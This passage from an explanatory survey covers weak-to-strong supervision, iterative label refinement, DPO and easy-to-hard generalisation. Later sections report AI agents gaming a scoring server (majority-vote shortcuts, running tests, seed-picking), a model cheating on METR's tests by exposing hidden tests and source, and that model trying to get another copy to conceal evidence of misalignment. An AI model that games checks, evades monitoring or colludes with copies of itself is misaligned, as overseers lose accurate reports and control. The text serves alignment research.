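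The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why one coefficient can't serve both purposes. Suppose that on one kind of prompt, the model has copied an error so thoroughly that it gives the right answer only 1% of the time, and the judge scores the right answer 1 point higher than the wrong one. On another kind of prompt, the model is right half the time, and the judge scores the wrong answer half a point higher.

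| | Right on the first kind | Right on the second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1% | 50% |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.1) | 99.6% | 0.7% |
| Strong penalty (β = 3) | 1.4% | 46% |

If the second kind of prompt is three times as common as the first, overall accuracy starts at 38% and falls to 25% with the weak penalty and 35% with the strong one.

### Repairing the demonstrations instead

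The researchers' alternative, *iterative label refinement* (ILR), uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations instead of training the model on the comparisons directly. Each round has five steps.

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not learn from.
4. Show the judge the existing answer to each prompt and the new proposal, and ask which is better.
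5. Replace the existing answer where the judge prefers the proposal, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the replacements the judge is most confident about.

The developers then take the original pretrained model and fine-tune it on the whole repaired dataset. The next round starts from that dataset.

The split matters because a model tends to outperform its demonstrators only on prompts it hasn't seen. On a prompt from its training data, it is likely to repeat the mistake it learned there, so the judge would be comparing responses that all contain the same mistake.

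Suppose that 60% of the existing answers and 70% of the proposals are right, and that their errors are independent. Both are right on 42% of prompts, so the judge's choice makes no difference there. Exactly one is right on another 46%. If the judge picks the right one 70% of the time, the share of right answers after the comparison is

0.42 + 0.70 × 0.46 = 0.74,

which is higher than for either source alone. (This leaves out the limit on replacements, which spreads the improvement over several rounds.) To improve on the original 60%, the judge has to be right in more than 0.18/0.46 of these cases, or about 39%. A judge worse than a coin toss can still help, because the proposals are better to begin with.

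That advantage shrinks as the dataset improves. Once the existing answers are as good as the proposals, the judge must be right more than half the time, which is the condition Ye and colleagues give. If 74% of the existing answers are correct but still only 70% of the proposals are, the judge must be right more than 55% of the time. In practice the proposals should improve too, since each round trains new models on better data.

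By the same arithmetic, replacing answers at random without a judge would raise accuracy from 60% to 70%. Ye and colleagues tried replacing 15% of the answers with new proposals each round in this way, and the models got worse on every task, a decline that even an unreliable judge prevented. The proposals therefore can't have kept the clear advantage that the example assumes. The researchers suggest the cause was model collapse, in which models deteriorate as they learn from their own unfiltered output.

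Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, give a theoretical reason to distrust refinement without a judge. They study methods that show a strong model some of the weak supervisor's answers and ask it to write better ones. In their framework, the model must infer from these flawed examples which of several ways of answering the developers want. It usually assigns some probability to the wrong ones, so its new answers still contain errors however many examples it sees. Their proof doesn't cover ILR, which also uses information from comparisons.

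### How ILR compared with DPO

ILR did better than DPO in all four pairings. The researchers also tested whether borrowing parts of ILR, or using a loss designed for noisy comparisons, would rescue DPO. These are the accuracies on GSM8K with the 2B model supervising the 7B model:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO, comparing the model's answers with the original demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
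| DPO with a noise-tolerant loss (cDPO) | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The second row shows that DPO still declined when it used ILR's kind of comparison, between a small model's answer and a larger model's. These comparisons might be easier for the judge than DPO's usual ones, between two answers from the same model, because the judge was trained to compare correct solutions with a small model's attempts. The noise-tolerant loss held up slightly better than the others. Another loss, rDPO, which assumes that labels flip at random, ended at 33.9%, below ordinary DPO, as one would expect given that the judge's errors were systematic.

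ILR's gains were modest, and its accuracy slipped in the fourth round. The repaired demonstrations became much more accurate when the judge was the program that always chose correctly, and approached or surpassed the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on correct solutions. Better judges therefore help ILR a great deal, but when demonstrations and comparisons are both reliable, DPO works well and ILR isn't needed.

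Models trained with ILR also moved much further from the first fine-tuned model than those trained with DPO, even after a single round. Moving this far is less risky with ILR because each mistake by the judge only puts one wrong answer into the dataset, or leaves one there, and the next model learns to imitate the mixture of right and wrong answers. DPO with a weak penalty for moving away from the first model exaggerates whatever the judge tends to prefer.

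Limited damage can still add up when a judge is consistently wrong about one kind of prompt. Suppose the judge always prefers the shorter "NOT IN" query, whichever source it comes from. In the example above, right answers would survive only where both sources had supplied one, and accuracy on those prompts would fall from 60% to 42%. The demonstrations as a whole might still improve, so the loss could be missed in an average score.

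### Hurried people as supervisors

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people recruited online, using ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and leaving out the unsafe requests. Workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, with one to two minutes for each and no searching. The researchers fine-tuned the 70B model on these answers, then ran two rounds each of ILR and DPO, collecting 1,000 human comparisons per method in each round. Workers had at most a minute for each comparison. GPT-4o judged the resulting models.

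Some demonstrations were plainly wrong. One worker, asked to explain random forests, described a forest that does not appear on any map. Although the model had learned from such answers, it generated one that described a random forest as a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. Another worker chose this answer to replace the original.

ILR improved the model quickly in both rounds. DPO improved the model slowly when the penalty was strong. When the penalty was weak, the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off. In each round of ILR, people chose the model's proposal with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the instructions. They did so less often in the second round, possibly because the proposals had become harder to judge or because there were fewer clear improvements left to make.

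These results most resembled the simulated runs with flawed demonstrations and *reliable* comparisons. The researchers infer that comparing answers to everyday instructions is fairly easy, even in a hurry. This fits the random forest example, since a worker who couldn't have defined the term might still recognise which answer was about the right subject. The inference rests on the pattern of results, not on a check of the workers' verdicts. If it is right, the human study supports ILR when people write poor demonstrations but compare answers reliably, and the only evidence for ILR when both are unreliable comes from the small models.

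For a closer match to tasks that are truly beyond people, Ye and colleagues suggest competition mathematics or programming.

### Wrong feedback in reinforcement learning

The experiment used DPO to represent preference training in general, and the researchers leave open whether RLHF with a reward model and PPO would fail in the same way. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, however, reports that DPO worked better when trained on a weak model's most confident comparisons than on the full set of human ones. Ye and colleagues also kept only confident comparisons, so confidence alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. A confident judge can still be wrong, and how often depends on the task.

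Later studies of reinforcement learning have mostly based rewards on answer keys instead of human preferences. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct answers in the key with the model's most common wrong answers. With up to 30% of the key wrong, most models learned nearly as well as with a correct key. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of it wrong, while Llama models did worse when 50% or more was wrong. On mathematics, Llama learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers.

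The researchers then varied the training a small Llama model received before reinforcement learning. With 70% of the answer key wrong, reinforcement learning helped the model most after extra pretraining on mathematical text followed by fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with only the final solutions helped much less, and neither kind of fine-tuning was enough without the extra pretraining. The worked reasoning all led to correct answers, so this comes close to the combination missing from Ye and colleagues' experiment, good demonstrations with bad feedback. The model sometimes improved under those conditions, but good demonstrations alone did not guarantee it.

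*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports worse results. With half the labels wrong, models performed much worse than those trained on clean data, and on difficult competition problems their performance began to decline after about 400 training steps. Five newer algorithms did no better than the standard one. The two studies are partly compatible, because a model can improve during training and still end up far below the level it would have reached with correct labels.

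Random errors are much easier to handle. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) rewarded a random 10% of wrong answers and withheld the reward from a random 20% of right ones. Two corrections based on these error rates brought average results on six math tests close to those from clean rewards. Error rates alone would not be enough to correct a weak judge's systematic errors.

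ILR and reinforcement learning can be used together. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for reinforcement learning with little data, includes methods that weigh a model's own answers against existing labels during training and replace labels that seem unreliable. Ye and colleagues propose running several rounds of ILR to remove copied errors, then PPO or DPO. Because fewer errors would be left to undo, the second stage could work under a stronger penalty.

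## Experiments in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), about two years before Ye and colleagues ran theirs. They wanted to prepare for models whose work people can no longer judge. In their experiments, a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system. Each experiment has three steps.

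1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Some of these labels are wrong.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could achieve with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three accuracies:

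PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's wrong labels. Weak-to-strong generalisation is any result above 0, where the student beats its supervisor. The PGR is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, an error of one point in measuring the student changes the PGR by 0.5.

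Burns and colleagues had a reason to expect the stronger model to do more than imitate its weaker supervisor. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to tell whether code does what a user asked for. If so, the labels only have to indicate which part of its existing knowledge the developers want it to use.

### Plain fine-tuning on three kinds of task

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. There were three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language tests, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, all converted to yes-or-no questions. The second was finding the best move in a chess puzzle. The third was reward modelling, which meant predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person had preferred.

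| Task | PGR after plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Language tests | Above 0.2 even across the largest gaps, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and above 0.4 across some small gaps |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tests, but on chess, larger students of the same supervisor recovered less, and some did worse than they had before any fine-tuning on puzzles. Training in several small steps, called *bootstrapping*, helped on chess. A small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. Bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tests and none in reward modelling.

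The reward modelling result matters most for RLHF, which depends on that step. Burns and colleagues do not settle why it was the worst result, but two of their experiments suggest possible reasons. One concerns overfitting. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping training at the peak raised the PGR by about 0.05, but a developer could identify the peak only with correct labels.

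The other clue came when Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, without showing it which answers people preferred. This raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, and together with ideal stopping it brought the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, similar to the other tasks. A model that has only been pretrained may not clearly represent what makes a good assistant reply until it has read many assistant replies. However, people or stronger models had written some of the answers, so the text itself may have given the student extra help.

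The "correct" labels in this task were also human choices, so they included human errors. A student that chose the better answer when the annotator had not would have been marked wrong, and the experiment can't show how often that happened. Burns and colleagues also didn't train a policy against the resulting reward models, so the models' accuracy is little evidence of how reliable they would be under optimisation.

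### A loss that lets the student disagree

Plain fine-tuning penalises the student whenever it departs from a label, even when the label is wrong. The *auxiliary confidence loss* reduces this pressure by treating the student's own verdict as a second label:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, supervisor's label) + α · CE(student, student's own verdict).

CE is cross-entropy, the loss that fine-tuning normally uses. The student's own verdict is its current probability rounded to 0 or 1. The two terms together are equivalent to training on one blended label,

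(1 − α) · supervisor's label + α · student's own verdict.

For example, the supervisor might give an answer a 30% chance of being correct while the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, or 82.5%. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 30%, whereas this loss pulls it up slightly, towards 82.5%. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so at first the student learns the task from the supervisor's labels alone.

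On the language tests, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5's performance. The student also copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. When the student was only a little larger than the supervisor, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. This is to be expected, because the loss favours the student's answers over the supervisor's, which helps only if the student's answers are better.

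The loss reinforces confident answers whether they are right or wrong. Using it also requires some information about the correct labels. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half the examples in each batch counted as positive, and they had balanced the data to make this true. A developer sorting a superhuman model's programs into safe and unsafe ones won't know the true proportions. The balancing made little difference on most of the tests, but it is practical only for tasks with a few possible labels, so it would not carry over directly to written answers or proofs. Burns and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and do not recommend deploying it.

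### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student that always agrees with its teacher has the same accuracy as the teacher. On yes-or-no questions, every disagreement either corrects one of the teacher's mistakes or introduces a new one. If the teacher is right on 60% of questions, the student is right on 70%, and they disagree on 20%, then the student has corrected the teacher's answer on 15% of questions and introduced a mistake on 5%. The student's gain in accuracy therefore can't exceed the rate of disagreement, but fine-tuning on the teacher's labels trains the student to disagree as little as possible.

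One explanation for why a student can outperform its supervisor is that some of the supervisor's errors are hard for the student to fit. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity on science questions. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student ended up far more accurate than its labels. When the labels came from a classifier that used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce every error and gained almost nothing. When they added random flips to these labels, the student roughly matched that classifier's accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the consistent ones. In the main experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to memorise them.

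Pretraining also helps explain why students can outperform their supervisors. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisors, and the ability to do so emerged partway through pretraining. It tended to correlate with how clearly a model represented general concepts as directions in its internal activity. The paper also analyses a simplified mathematical model, in which a student that starts from a random state can't learn a hard concept from the available data even with correct labels, while one that starts close enough to the concept improves until the supervisor's bias stops it. Other theorists have found settings in which students beat their teachers without pretraining,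 so pretraining isn't logically required.

Fine-tuning on flawed labels can also improve a student model's internal representation of the correct answer more than it improves the model's own answers. On some of the language tests, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the large model's internal activity, and it reached 72% accuracy. When they first fine-tuned the large model on the weak supervisor's labels, a classifier trained the same way reached 78%. Fine-tuning the full model on correct labels reached 82%. However, a developer without correct labels couldn't train such a classifier.

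### A theorem about disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a guarantee for models that predict numbers:

error(student) ≤ error(teacher) − misfit.

The error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the truth, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The theorem makes three assumptions:

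- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that a weighted average of any two of them also belongs to the set. This holds if fine-tuning changes only the last, linear layer of a network.
- The set contains the truth.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher over all inputs, as it would with unlimited data.

The teacher can be any function. The proof is geometric. The student is the point in the set nearest to the teacher, and the truth is another point in the set. Because the set is convex, it contains the whole line segment from the student to the truth, so no point on that segment is closer to the teacher than the student is. The angle at the student between the teacher and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two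 squared distances, which is the inequality above.

Suppose a database job always takes 5 minutes, but the teacher predicts 4 minutes in the morning and 8 in the afternoon. With equally many jobs in each half of the day, the teacher's mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A student that can give only one number for all jobs will learn to predict 6, the average of the teacher's predictions. Its misfit is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, and its squared error is 1, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student drops the difference between morning and afternoon because it can't represent it, but it still copies the teacher's average overestimate of one minute.

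A student able to represent the teacher exactly would have a misfit of zero, and the theorem would not guarantee any gain. This is a concern for language models because developers usually adjust many layers, which makes the set non-convex and gives the student more ways to fit its teacher's mistakes. Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds, with extra error terms, when the data is limited and the student can only approximate the truth. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the cross-entropy loss used in classification. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by averaging several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

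Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove limits in both directions for classification, where C is a constant and KL divergence measures both error and misfit:

error(teacher) − C·√misfit ≤ error(student) ≤ error(teacher) + C·√misfit.

The left side limits how much the student can gain. Fine-tuning reduces the misfit, so the more successful it is, the less the student can improve. The right side shows that the same amount of disagreement could also make the student worse. A developer therefore can't conclude from a student's disagreement with its supervisor that the student has improved, unless something like the convexity assumption holds.

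### Why human supervisors may be harder to surpass

Burns and colleagues admit two important differences between their experiments and the problem they want to solve. The more serious one is that human errors may be easier to imitate than those of a small model, because pretraining gives a language model far more practice at predicting people than at predicting small classifiers. A superhuman student could therefore easily learn to simulate its human supervisors, errors included.

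Burns and colleagues tested what happens when the supervisor is trivially easy to copy. They added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt and asked the student for its own. The average PGR fell from roughly 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from roughly 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, because real prompts don't contain the annotator's verdict. But a model that predicts annotators well enough can work out the verdict for itself. Some human errors also follow an obvious pattern. If an annotator approves every query that uses "NOT IN", the student can reproduce the mistake by looking for those two words.

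The other difference is that the students' pretraining data probably included correct answers, written by capable people, to many of the test questions or to similar ones. The labels therefore only had to bring out knowledge that was already in the data. A superhuman model will know things that nobody has written down, and that knowledge may be harder to bring out.

An experiment with images partly addresses this worry. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time. The student used features from DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without labels. When trained on AlexNet's labels, the student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, which is a PGR of about 0.42. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that a model has never seen anyone express. However, the categories were ordinary ones, such as animals and objects, which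 people understand well.

The plan behind the research also assumes that pretrained models have no long-term goals of their own and won't hide what they know. The experiments don't test this assumption.

### When the effect fails

The student overfit in the language tests as it did in reward modelling. Stopping training when the student did best on the correct labels gave a PGR 0.15 higher than training to the end, and 0.10 higher than stopping when the student best matched the weak labels. A developer without correct labels has to use something like the weak-label rule, so part of the measured gain can't be achieved in practice.

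The amount of data also matters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a theoretical paper, includes a small experiment on artificial data. With 75 weakly labelled examples, the student memorised the labels and did about as well as its teacher on new examples. With 2,000, it also memorised the labels but surpassed its teacher. With 20,000, it surpassed its teacher early in training, then lost part of the gain as training continued. This suggests that collecting more labels from a biased supervisor can make it more important to stop training at the right time. In a different framework, Somerstep and colleagues prove that brief training on weak labels does not in general converge on the truth, however much data is available, because it mixes two biased sources, the original model and the supervisor.

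Close imitation can also damage a student that is already better than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a student with 7 billion parameters scored 56.7% on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 51.3%. When the researchers trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities token by token, the student's score fell to about 50%.

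They then transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher. The student earned a reward for each token equal to

ln( teacher's probability after RL / teacher's probability before RL ).

If reinforcement learning had doubled the probability of a step, the reward was ln 2, or 0.69, whether the probability had gone from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. The teacher's original preferences therefore cancelled out, as the starting policy does in DPO's formula for the reward. Training on this reward raised the student's score to 63.1% and a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 72.5% to 77.6%. However, the teacher had learned from problems with checkable answers. The method passed on sound supervision efficiently, so the result is only weak evidence about supervisors who don't know what is right.

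Errors that both models share are harder to detect. If a student and a supervisor are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, and about 94% of those shared answers are right. If they make exactly the same mistakes, for example because both learned the same popular misconceptions, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. A method that trusts labels the student agrees with will then keep those errors. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that closely correlated scores from a weak and a strong model may reflect common errors rather than a good match with human preferences.

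Supervision also becomes less reliable under distribution shift, when the examples differ from those the supervisor learned on. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which confident but wrong labels then destabilised the student's learning. It proposes training a function to estimate from internal activity which weak labels are trustworthy. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method, training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped only when the labels were very poor, at about 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once they reached 70% to 80%. Their supervisors' confidence was usually a fair measure of accuracy, but they were labelling data much like their training data. Under distribution shift, a supervisor may stay confident while becoming less accurate, as an expert might when moving from familiar proofs to an entirely new kind.

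A strong model might also appear well aligned only on cases its weak supervisor understands. Osooli and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues found such failures in 2025 in models trained with DPO and a similar method. Osooli and colleagues studied four combinations of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two public datasets about helpful and harmless answers. They counted how many of the strong model's errors were "blind-spot deception", in which the strong model confidently prefers the wrong answer while the weak model is unsure. With a threshold of 0.1, for instance, an error counts if the strong model scores the right answer below 0.4 and the weak model scores it between 0.4 and 0.6.

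Of the statistics they examined, the spread of the strong model's scores was most strongly associated with such errors, and they suggest using it as an early warning. Despite its name, the measure of these errors records mistakes and does not measure intent. A high value might also mean only that the weak model is often unsure. If the weak model is unsure about half of all examples, half of the strong model's confident errors would be among those examples by chance. To show that the strong model behaves better where its supervisor can judge its answers, researchers would have to compare its error rate on examples the weak model is sure about with its error rate on the rest.

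### Claude agents look for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt by Wen, Qiu and colleagues to automate this research. They used two small open models from the Qwen family, a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

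They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start, and the agents shared findings on a forum. None of them had the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked to get a PGR. After five days and 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000, their PGR reached 0.97. Without the different starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and scored much lower, though their PGR was still almost three times the human one.

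Several of the agents' methods rely on the strong model's judgement, as the confidence loss does. One, with a PGR of 0.78, has the untrained strong model compare each pair of answers under several prompts and in both orders. It then estimates how likely the supervisor's label is to be wrong on each pair, for example when the label conflicts with a stable preference in the strong model. It combines the strong model's preferences and the supervisor's labels into corrected labels, trains the student on them, and repeats the correction using the student's predictions. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, puts extra weight on examples where the supervisor's label agrees with a pattern in the strong model's internal activity. It then adjusts the student to be confident and to choose the same answer when the order is reversed. A student can be confident and consistent but still wrong, so these adjustments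 would not remove an error that both models share.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports how well the two best methods worked on new tasks. The researchers kept the methods fixed but allowed their settings to change. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, still twice the human result for code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the second method depended on the strong model's initial judgements, which were much less accurate for code.

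Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and data. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full study identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. Sonnet's base model showed only faint preferences between the answers, so the method had little to correct the labels with. The researchers suspect that they asked for those preferences too simply, by making the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. One trial of one method can't settle whether the ideas work at that scale, but the near-perfect score on the small models doesn't guarantee that they will.

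The agents also tried to game the score. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. On the coding task, one ran the programs against tests to see which were correct. Another grouped programs by which language model seemed to have written them, because some models were right more often than others. Because scoring was unlimited, agents also tried different random seeds and kept the one that scored best. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected. They had reserved mathematics and coding for testing finished methods, because these tasks offered so many shortcuts that had nothing to do with supervision. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

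The agents' search depended on correct labels, because the server needed them to calculate each PGR. People supervising a superhuman model would not have those labels. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct labels many times, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tests until the end. Researchers could still develop a method on tasks with known answers and then apply it to tasks where nobody knows the answers, but only if the method transfers reliably. So far, the agents' best methods have done so only in part.

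## Training on easy labels, automatic checks or no labels

A strong model can outperform a weak supervisor, but it also copies some of the supervisor's consistent errors. Developers could avoid asking people for judgements they can't make reliably by training only on problems that people can label correctly, having a program check the answers, or having the model label the data itself.

### From easy problems to hard ones

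*Easy-to-hard generalisation* is improvement on hard problems after training only on easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured it by the *supervision gap recovered*:

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

The three terms are the model's accuracies on hard test questions after training on easy questions, with no training, and after training on hard questions. If these are 48%, 40% and 50%, the SGR is 80%. The SGR's baseline is the strong model without training, whereas the PGR's baseline is the weak supervisor.

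The SGR was between 70% and 100% on school science, college science, trivia and maths word problems when Llama 2 70B had at most ten example questions in its prompt. On the science questions, a model trained on easy labels that were 10% wrong even did better on hard questions than one trained on hard labels that were 20% wrong. But easy data helped less when it was much easier than the test questions. On college questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

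Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples brought out knowledge the model already had, because ten easy questions couldn't have taught it college chemistry. They couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) suggested that the ability to judge solutions carries over from easy problems to hard ones better than the ability to write them. They trained reward models on the three easier levels of a set of competition maths problems, then used them to score solutions at the two harder levels. When a model wrote many solutions to a problem, a vote weighted by these scores beat a simple majority vote, and its advantage was larger on the harder problems.

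Using the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning helped much less. With PPO, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones, or about three more of the roughly 260 hard problems in the test. With repeated rounds of DPO on problems of all levels, its accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%. A reward model good enough to choose among a model's existing answers may therefore still be a poor target for training.

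Newer evidence is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty. Their formula, taken from school testing, gives the chance of a right answer as σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is the logistic function also used in the Bradley-Terry model. They divided each dataset into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training usually helped most at neighbouring levels. The gains were smaller at distant levels, where models sometimes did worse than before training.

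Their ranking had little to do with what people find difficult. Problems with more solution steps tended to be harder for models in one set of maths problems (a correlation of 0.49), but not in another (−0.08). The "easy" questions in earlier studies may therefore have included many that were hard for the models, which would make the generalisation look more impressive than it was. Kordi and colleagues also started from models that had already been post-trained, so easy examples may have had less knowledge left to bring out.

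People can label only the problems that are easy enough for them. If difficulty for people differs from difficulty for models, those labels will also cover some problems that are hard for models. This helps with tasks within human reach, but it doesn't establish how a model will do on problems that nobody can solve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that developers can't measure generalisation to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it. For instance, people can judge ordinary writing fairly reliably, but a model trained on their judgements might still argue badly about an open research question. Developers would need either a theory that predicts when such training generalises or a better way to judge the research itself.

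### Rewards from automatic checks

When a program can check answers, developers can train a model directly on hard problems through reinforcement learning, using the result of the check as the reward. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) cites mathematics and programming as fields where this works well.

With automatic checks, nobody has to write a good solution or even understand one, so human ability doesn't limit the model's. How far the model can surpass humans depends on the kind of check. An answer key works only for problems somebody has already solved, though the model may find a better way to solve them. A proof checker also works on open problems, as long as somebody has stated the theorem correctly.

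The model must sometimes succeed, or there is nothing to reward. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, 64 attempts have a 0.6% chance of including a success. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training works poorly on such problems, and that penalising wrong answers alone can make the model worse. Developers can first give the model easier versions of the problems. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) used this approach to make up to 18.9% of previously unsolved training problems solvable, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

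A reward for the final answer also gives no information about which steps were right. A model that reaches the correct number through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly.

The larger limitation is that most work cannot be checked automatically. No program can determine whether a research plan is wise or whether a report emphasises the right things. Even for code, a test covers only the cases its author thought of. Developers can train a model on the parts of a job that a program can check and hope that it also improves at the rest, but this relies on the same kind of generalisation as training on easy problems.

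### Cheating on the checks

A model can also pass a check without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

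The measured time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Its tests also contain few very long tasks, with only five of the 228 meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Counting every pass as genuine would have made the model's time horizon at least 24 times as high as it is under METR's usual rule.

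METR was testing the model, not training it. But if a check like this supplied the reward in training, every cheat that developers missed would make cheating more likely. Penalising only the cheats they caught could teach the model to avoid detection, as with answers that mislead human judges.

For this reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, which reduced the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade monitoring. In some cases that OpenAI described to METR, the model had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

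### Labels that fit together

Another approach uses no labels from people or programs. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, assume that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness, so developers only need to find labels that match them. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), takes a set of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct", and searches for true-or-false labels that fit together. It scores a labelled set D by

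U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

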